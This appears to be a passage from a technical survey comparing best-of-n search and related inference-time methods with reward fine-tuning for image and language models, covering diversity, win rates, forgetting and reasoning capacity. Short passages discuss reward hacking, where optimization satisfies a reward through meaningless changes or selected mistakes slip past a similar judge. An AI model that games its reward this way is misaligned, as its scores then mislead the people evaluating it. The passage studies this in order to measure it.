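Plain best-of-4 provided most of the improvement, and steering added 0.003 to 0.022. The comparison with fine-tuning is uneven because the fine-tuned models generated only one image per prompt and had not been trained on ImageReward. Steering also improved the DPO models' scores, so developers can combine training and search.

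Early previews are unreliable because many different pictures are still possible when much noise remains, and the preview is close to their average. *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off for image editing: most scorers are designed for clean pictures, so scoring later is more accurate but saves less compute. Copying half-finished pictures also reduces variety, since several finished pictures may come from the same one.

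### Sampling the tilted distribution without training

*Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) introduces DAS, which also selects among particles but first moves each one along the gradient of the reward. The selection weights correct for this move, so with enough particles the pictures again follow the tilted distribution. Because early previews are poor, DAS gives the reward almost no influence at first and raises it to full strength after about 90 of 100 steps. With this gradual increase, four to eight particles were enough to get both high aesthetic scores and high ImageReward, whereas without it even 32 particles gave high aesthetic scores but low ImageReward.

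Kim and colleagues compared DAS on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO, AlignProp and simple guidance, which follows the reward's gradient with a single picture and no selection. They optimized either the aesthetic score or PickScore, then measured diversity and two held-out scores, HPSv2 and ImageReward. The fine-tuned models scored well on the reward they had trained on but lost diversity and did poorly on the held-out scores. Guidance kept the diversity but raised the reward much less. DAS matched or beat the fine-tuned models on the reward and kept diversity and held-out scores high.

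*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* compares DRaFT and DAS at equal reward. Both raised the aesthetic score from the base model's 5.40 to 7.22. DRaFT lowered ImageReward from 0.90 to 0.19 and diversity from 0.65 to 0.46, while DAS raised ImageReward to 1.07 and kept diversity at 0.65. DRaFT's ImageReward varied a lot between runs, but the difference in diversity is large and consistent.

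Kim and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence that fine-tuning minimizes. If the target distribution contains two equally likely kinds of picture, a model that draws only one kind has a divergence from the target of just log 2, or 0.69 nats, so training can settle there. This can't be the whole explanation for DDPO and ordinary AlignProp, which have no KL penalty and therefore don't optimize toward the tilted distribution. But AlignProp with a KL penalty also lost diversity, which fits their account better.

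The choice of target doesn't fully explain DAS's diversity either, because the target was very steep, as it was for adjoint matching. For the aesthetic reward, an extra 0.1 points multiplied an image's odds by about 22,000. DAS used 16 particles, far too few to reach such a target, and falling short of it may have kept the images diverse.

DAS also did well when reward queries were scarce. Kim and colleagues allowed 1,024 queries of the aesthetic score, used them to train a substitute reward model, and optimized against it. The fine-tuning method SEIKO reached an aesthetic score of 6.88, slightly above 6.77 for DAS, but its ImageReward score was −0.31, compared with 1.25 for DAS.

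### Following the gradient into the noise

Reward backpropagation normally updates the model's weights, but it can instead adjust the starting noise for one picture and leave the model unchanged. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) introduced this approach as DOODL. DOODL differentiates a score of the finished picture through the whole sampler, using an invertible version of the denoising process to save memory. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) reports that DOODL takes about ten minutes per picture.

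ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds because it uses generators that draw a picture in a single step. The gradient then passes through the network only once, which also prevents it from exploding or vanishing over many steps. Each of up to 50 updates is

ε ← ε + η · ∇[K(ε) + Σ λᵢ rᵢ(x, g(ε, x))]

where ε is the noise, g is the generator, η is the step size, and the rᵢ are four reward models with weights λᵢ. The term K(ε) keeps the noise at a normal length:

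K(ε) = (d − 1) · log ‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

Here d is the number of values in the noise. K is largest when ‖ε‖ = √(d − 1), which is about 128 for the 16,384 values that Stable Diffusion uses for a 512×512-pixel image.

In user studies, people preferred ReNO's images to SDXL's nearly twice as often as the reverse. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, 50 ReNO updates take about as much as best-of-150 with the same generator, which would be a fairer comparison. Ma and colleagues tried gradient search on ImageNet and found no significant advantage over zero-order search, even though gradient search takes more compute.

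Reward hacking can occur even when the model's weights are frozen. K controls only the length of the noise vector, so optimization can reach noises that best-of-n would practically never draw. For example, a vector whose 16,384 entries are all 1 has almost exactly the right length. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) warns that methods of this kind can satisfy the reward through small changes to the noise that have no visible meaning. To limit this, Eyring and colleagues use several reward models and few updates.

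### How many samples is training worth?

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) improves on the earlier, uneven comparison between search and fine-tuning. It compares best-of-n from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with single images from the public Flow-GRPO model on 398 new GenEval-style prompts. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both accepted it.

A single picture was correct for 41.2% of prompts with the base model and 68.0% with the trained one. With a perfect picker, which always finds a correct picture if there is one, the base model would need about 7.5 pictures per prompt to match one from the trained model. When an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text did the picking, best-of-16 reached only 58.8% and best-of-32 only 60.3%. The base model's sets of 16 pictures contained a correct one for 75.6% of prompts, so the picker missed a correct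 picture for about 17% of prompts and had none to choose from for about 24%.

People then judged whether the pictures were correct. The table gives the share of pictures chosen from the base model that were correct minus the share of single pictures from the trained model that were correct, in percentage points. "Position" prompts specify where one object should be relative to another, such as to its left.

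| Who chose the base model's picture | All prompts | No position | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-billion-parameter picker, 16 pictures | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| 38-billion-parameter picker, 16 pictures | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| A person, 8 pictures | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

The overall result depends on the mix of prompts. For four fifths of them, a modest search worked as well as training. For position prompts, a person found a correct picture among eight from the base model only 52% of the time, while a single picture from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. The trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model failed in all 128 attempts. The base model solved only ten of those with 1,024 attempts, so best-of-n is not a realistic substitute for training for some prompts.

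The automatic judges measured the gap inaccurately. A detector similar to Flow-GRPO's training reward measured it at 10.8 points, about twice what people saw. A judge similar to the picker found no gap, because it accepted 35% of the wrong pictures that the picker had chosen but only 19% of the trained model's wrong pictures. Selection favours mistakes that the picker misses, and a similar judge tends to miss them too.

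Best-of-16 uses 16.4 times as much compute per prompt as generating one picture with the trained model. At that rate, 1,000 GPU-hours of training are recovered after about 134,000 prompts. Flow-GRPO needed about 2,000 hours, which raises the number to 267,000, while a newer and faster training method would lower it to about 36,000. These figures assume that the developer trains once. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) points out that training ties a reward to one checkpoint, so every new model, reward or version needs another run.

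### Training a model to imitate the search

A developer can avoid running a search on every request by training the model on what the search finds. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* introduces a method of this kind called DAV. In each round, a particle search using the current model finds high-reward images, and the model then learns to reproduce the denoising paths that led to them. This is a form of expert iteration that restores the search step, much as in the original work on Hex. DAV-KL adds a penalty for drift from the base model. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic score as the reward.

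| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity (LPIPS-A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DAS, search only | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| DAV, no search after training | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL, no search after training | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAV, with search after training | 9.18 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

DAV reached a higher reward than DAS without any search at generation time, and its ImageReward score stayed near the base model's. DAV lost some diversity, even with the KL penalty. Training used 40 simple animal prompts, so the results don't show how well the imitation would work on varied requests.

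To raise the aesthetic score, DAV needed both the search and a search target updated to the current model in every round. The score did not rise when the researchers replaced the search with exponential weights on the model's own samples, as in reward-weighted regression, or when they kept searching for the original model's tilted distribution instead of the current model's. The search is still DAV's most compute-intensive step, but the developer runs it during training and not for every picture served.

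## What each method keeps of a language model's behaviour

A language model that scores a higher reward may handle unfamiliar prompts worse, give less varied answers, or become worse at other tasks. A method that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

### New prompts and varied answers

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three ways of using LLaMA-7B. The first used a model with only supervised training on example answers, which is the base model here. The other two applied either best-of-16 or PPO to that model. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and following instructions, and GPT-4 judged whether each output was better than a reference answer. They also tested the models on prompts unlike the training data, such as news articles and instructions with several steps that build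 on one another.

Best-of-16 wrote the best summaries, followed by PPO and then the supervised model, for both Reddit posts and news articles. All three did worse on news articles, by about the same amount. For best-of-16, the drop seems to come from the generator rather than the reward model, which predicted human choices almost as well on news articles (71.6%) as on Reddit posts (75.8%). On instructions, PPO beat best-of-16 and generalized much better than the supervised model to the multi-step instructions. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why the order changed between the two tasks.

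To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. PPO's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the supervised model's, in both wording and meaning. A third measure, which counts logical contradictions between outputs, showed no clear difference. Across different posts, PPO's summaries were slightly more alike than the supervised model's, while best-of-16's were at least as varied in wording and meaning. Selecting by reward therefore doesn't explain PPO's loss of variety across posts. But PPO lost the most variety among summaries of the same post, and they did not report variety within a post for best-of-16.

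A stronger KL penalty lowered both PPO's performance and the variety of its summaries for each post. A strong enough penalty would leave the model identical to the more varied base model, so this can't hold for every penalty, but a developer can't assume that a somewhat stronger one will restore diversity. The supervised step may also affect diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs in different ways.

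### Why best-of-n wins so often

Best-of-n's win rate is the probability that its output scores higher than a single draw from the base model. If the scores are continuous, so that ties never occur, the win rate follows from a simple counting argument. Best-of-n draws n outputs and its opponent draws one, all from the same distribution. Each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to be the highest, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and best-of-n wins with probability

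n / (n + 1)

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is only an upper bound in general. In the three-output example, it gives 67%, while best-of-2 wins 63% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked whether any other method could win more often at the same KL. Rank the base model's outputs from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. An output at rank u beats a random draw from the base model with probability u, so the win rate is the average of u. The best distribution is then the exponential tilt with u as the reward, which multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(c·u). Its win rate and KL are

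win rate = 1/(1 − e⁻ᶜ) − 1/c

KL = c · (win rate) − log((eᶜ − 1)/c)

Choosing c so that the KL matches that of best-of-n gives:

| n | KL (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% |

Best-of-n is less than one percentage point below the optimum at n = 2, and the gap shrinks quickly as n grows.

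Best-of-n is also the exact optimum of a slightly different objective. It multiplies each output's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the output's rank from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). This factor is proportional to exp((n − 1) · log u), so best-of-n is the exponential tilt with log u as the reward and a KL penalty weight of 1/(n − 1). *BOND* points out that the logarithm makes avoiding bad outputs more important than finding excellent ones. Moving from rank 0.01 to 0.02 increases log u as much as moving from 0.5 to 1. The paper conjectures that this makes best-of-n less prone to exploiting a flawed reward, but doesn't test this separately.

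A high win rate doesn't guarantee a high average reward, because a narrow win counts as much as a large one. In Verdun and colleagues' example, best-of-n mostly replaced the worst output with one that was hardly better, which is enough to win. The two goals can converge for long texts. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that best-of-n approaches the exponential tilt of the actual reward if n grows exponentially with the text's length. But at 0.01 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens would need about 22,000 samples.

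The win rate is also only as reliable as the reward model's scores. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) constructs a worst case in which the reward model gives the same top score to a group of outputs. A method that relies on these scores cannot distinguish between the outputs, so all the true value can lie in the part of the group that it picks least often.

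### Training best-of-n into the weights

Several groups have trained models to match best-of-n's output distribution with a single sample, which avoids drawing n samples for every request. The simplest way is one round of fine-tuning on the best of n samples. In theory this is enough, but Gui and colleagues found it improved the model only slightly.

Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst sample. Let the gap be the change in the log-odds of the best sample over the worst:

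gap = log[p(y_best|x) / p(y_worst|x)] − log[p₀(y_best|x) / p₀(y_worst|x)]

BoNBoN minimizes

−α · log p(y_best|x) + (1 − α) · (gap − target)²

with target = (n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

The target is the average gap under best-of-n itself, which changes the log-odds of the best output over the worst by (n − 1) · (log u_best − log u_worst). For a random output, −log u has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Its average is 1/n for the best of n outputs and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n for the worst. The difference is the sum in the formula, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). For n = 8, the target is about 18 nats.

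Each term makes up for a weakness in the other. A model can widen the gap by making both the best and worst samples less likely, as long as the worst sample's probability falls further. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and in practice it went to very long ones. The first term prevents this by keeping the best sample likely.

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN with n = 8 on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, for dialogue and summarization. It reached a higher win rate for a given amount of drift than DPO or the related method IPO, which also trains on pairs. At similar win rates, the other methods nearly doubled the average response length, and the estimated KL did not reflect this change well. Gui and colleagues used the same reward model to rank the training samples and judge the results, so the experiment can't detect overoptimization. They also didn't test a policy-gradient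 method.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, used PPO but changed the reward. A lower bound on their objective, which worked about as well as the full version, is

(n − 1) · E[log F(y)] − KL(p ‖ p₀)

where F(y) is the share of the base model's outputs that score below y. They estimated F before training, usually from 200 samples per prompt. Here n is only a number in the formula, so a larger n doesn't require more samples.

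They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using many penalty strengths for each method, and then found the models that no other trained model beat on both reward and KL. The table shows how many of these models came from each method. The second column uses win rate instead of average reward.

| Method | Share of best models, reward and KL | Share of best models, win rate and KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
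| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| PPO on the raw reward | 33% | 4% |
| DPO | 10% | 42% |
| BoNBoN | 7% | 4% |

Best-of-n without training did better than all of them. Since variational best-of-n also uses PPO, its advantage over ordinary PPO comes mainly from the different reward. The advantage is much larger for win rate, which is what a rank-based reward should improve. BoNBoN did much worse here than in its own paper, as often happens when a new method is tested by people who didn't propose it.

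Amini and colleagues scored the summaries with a larger reward model that they hadn't used in training. Variational best-of-n clearly beat ordinary PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but the two were about equal at 0.75 and 1. Both objectives apply to the model at a temperature of 1, where the methods were about equal, so the summarization results are weaker evidence for the new objective than the film-review results.

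*BOND* combines the two approaches by minimizing a weighted sum of the KL divergences in both directions:

(1 − w) · KL(best-of-n ‖ p) + w · KL(p ‖ best-of-n)

The gradient of the first term is filtered fine-tuning on the best of n samples. The gradient of the second is a policy gradient with log u as the reward and a KL penalty. In a summarization test with n = 8, filtered fine-tuning alone raised the outputs' ranks more slowly than the policy gradient alone. An equal mixture of the two raised them about as well as the policy gradient and reduced both divergences.

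The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three samples per prompt, one from the current model and two from the slowly updated anchor. The current model's sample gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor samples, and 0 otherwise. A sample of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −¼ · log 16 = log 0.5, which is the log of its rank. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL than a plain policy gradient with any of four penalty strengths. Google then used it to train several open Gemma models. The comparison measured the proxy reward, so it shows that J-BOND optimizes more efficiently, but not that overoptimization starts later.

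All three papers found filtered fine-tuning on best-of-n samples inefficient, which fits RAFT's shortfall against best-of-32.

### Forgetting other tasks

None of these experiments tested whether training damaged unrelated skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor* by comparing GRPO with supervised training on answers from outside sources. Their GRPO runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

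A method that learns less may also forget less, so researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old skills. At equal skill on the new task, models trained with GRPO kept their old skills almost unchanged, while models trained with supervised learning lost a substantial part of theirs. The difference was largest on maths. A 7-billion-parameter robot model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

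The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from the base model on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this shift as KL(p₀ ‖ p), the reverse of the usual direction. For the language models, a quadratic curve in this KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had produced the model. They checked other explanations in a small image classifier that had to tell even digits from odd ones. KL(p₀ ‖ p) explained 96% of the variation there and the usual KL(p ‖ p₀) explained 93%, but measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58%.

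Shenfeld and colleagues also used the classifier to test directly whether policy gradients themselves limit forgetting. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different sets of labels were equally accurate. The researchers calculated the accurate labels closest to the base model's predictions and used them for supervised training. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's retention. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on what the model learns to output than on the algorithm used to train it.

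### Fresh samples or failed answers?

Unlike supervised training on outside answers, GRPO uses fresh samples from the current model and lowers the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by comparing four methods on the chemistry task. 1–0 REINFORCE draws fresh answers and trains only on the correct ones, which makes it filtered fine-tuning with new samples at every step. It preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which trains on outside pairs of right and wrong answers, caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training.

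This contradicts Lai and colleagues, who attributed the retention to negative examples in a paper from the same period. The test is persuasive but covers only one task and one 3-billion-parameter model, and SimPO's loss differs from GRPO's in other ways.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were instruction following, general knowledge and the number puzzle Countdown. They compared GRPO, supervised training on a 70-billion-parameter model's correct answers, and Self-SFT, which is one round of filtered fine-tuning on the base model's own answers. Self-SFT caused much more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain on the new task. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then didn't improve as much on the new task, even with five times as many passes over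 the data.

Drawing new answers at the start of each pass, as RAFT does, substantially reduced forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty usually made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

| Training method | Source of the answers | Trains on wrong answers | Forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training | Outside | No | High |
| SimPO | Outside | Yes | High |
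| Self-SFT | Base model, sampled once | No | Higher than GRPO |
| Filtered fine-tuning, resampled each pass | Current model | No | Much reduced |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | Current model, every step | No | Low |
| GRPO | Current model, every step | Yes | Low |

The poor result for Self-SFT is surprising, because in theory its target is the best possible one. Suppose a share s of the base model's answers is right, and write p_right for the distribution that remains after discarding the wrong ones. For any model q that gives only right answers,

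KL(q ‖ p₀) = log(1/s) + KL(q ‖ p_right)

The second term is zero only when q equals p_right, so plain rejection sampling gives the perfectly accurate model closest to the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove the same result.

A probable explanation is that real training doesn't learn the whole distribution of right answers, because the model is trained on only a few samples and may memorize them. Suppose 10% of the base model's answers are right, and one of them has 100 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8 each. Learning p_right requires a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the base model, but always giving that one answer requires 22. Fresh samples reduce the risk of memorization because they keep adding different right answers to the training data.

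Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the direction of the KL divergence each method minimizes. Supervised training minimizes the KL from the target to the model, which penalizes missing any part of the target. Reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse, which penalizes output where the target has little probability. When they modelled the language model as a single bell curve that had to move to a new task, supervised training preserved more of what the model already knew. When they used separate curves for old knowledge and the new task, reinforcement learning moved only the new-task curve and left the other almost intact, while supervised training lost 12% of the overlap with the old knowledge. The simulation shows that this mechanism is possible, but a real language model is far more complicated.

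Using wrong answers as negative examples helps to preserve the variety of a model's solutions on the task being trained, whereas fresh samples appear to protect its skills on other tasks. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, training on fresh right answers alone lowered pass@256 on maths, while training on wrong ones preserved it.

### More drift than best-of-n, less than outside data

These results are consistent with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that PPO needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same reward. The two findings compare policy gradients with different alternatives. Best-of-n stays very close to the base model, while training on outside answers can move the model much further than PPO or best-of-n does. If KL predicts forgetting, policy gradients should therefore forget more than best-of-n but can forget much less than training on outside answers.

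The three-output example shows the order. Suppose a verifier accepts both B and C, and each method runs until 99% of its outputs are correct. Best-of-n breaks ties at random, the policy gradient is exact, and the outside data contains only C.

| Method | A | B | C | KL from base (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Best-of-9 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
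| Policy gradient | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| Supervised training on C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 2.17 |

Best-of-9 keeps the original 3-to-1 ratio of B to C, which gives the lowest KL possible at this accuracy. The policy gradient drifts further because the model produces B more often than C, so B's score rises faster. Supervised training drifts most because its examples contain only the answer that the base model rarely gave. The order is the same when KL is measured in the direction that Shenfeld and colleagues use, with values of 2.09, 2.20 and 3.28 nats.

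Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradients end at the accurate model closest to the base. They don't end there in the example because the proof treats training as a series of exact filtering and fitting steps, and ordinary gradient steps behave differently. When PPO trains a real language model, noisy updates add further drift. Training on outside data doesn't have to cause much drift. If the answers in that data had the same 3-to-1 mix of B and C, supervised training could match best-of-n.

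Best-of-n also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a developer can apply it to one task without affecting any other. KL measured on the new task doesn't capture this advantage.

### Can reinforcement learning add new abilities?

In the three-output example, the policy gradient improves accuracy but cuts the probability of C, also a correct answer, from 10% to 4%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar narrowing on a larger scale, for models trained on problems with checkable answers. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models found, and the range of problems the models could solve often shrank as training continued. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results, but training on a stronger model's answers could add new ways of reasoning.

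A model can improve on single attempts but solve fewer problems overall. Suppose the base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, while the trained model always solves seven and never solves the other three. The trained model's pass@1 is 70%, but the base model overtakes it at 12 attempts and has a pass@64 of 99.9%. Real differences are usually much smaller. They were one to two points for GRPO in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Chaudhry.

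Training does not always narrow the range of a model's outputs. ReST-EM and expert iteration both raised pass@k, although part of those gains may reflect learning to finish and format answers. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) links the loss of diversity to training for too long. If so, stopping earlier should preserve more diversity.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the 2025 conclusion, arguing that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The choice of problems plausibly matters because GRPO gets almost no learning signal from problems the model rarely solves. If a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight answers contains a right one only 0.08% of the time. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate to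 one in 100, 7.7% of groups contain a right answer. The 2025 result may reflect how developers chose their training problems as much as reinforcement learning itself.

The dispute also depends on what counts as a new ability. A language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, so with enough attempts the base model could in principle solve any problem. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, it can technically already solve it, but training that raises the rate to one in ten gives a new ability to a developer who can't run a million attempts.
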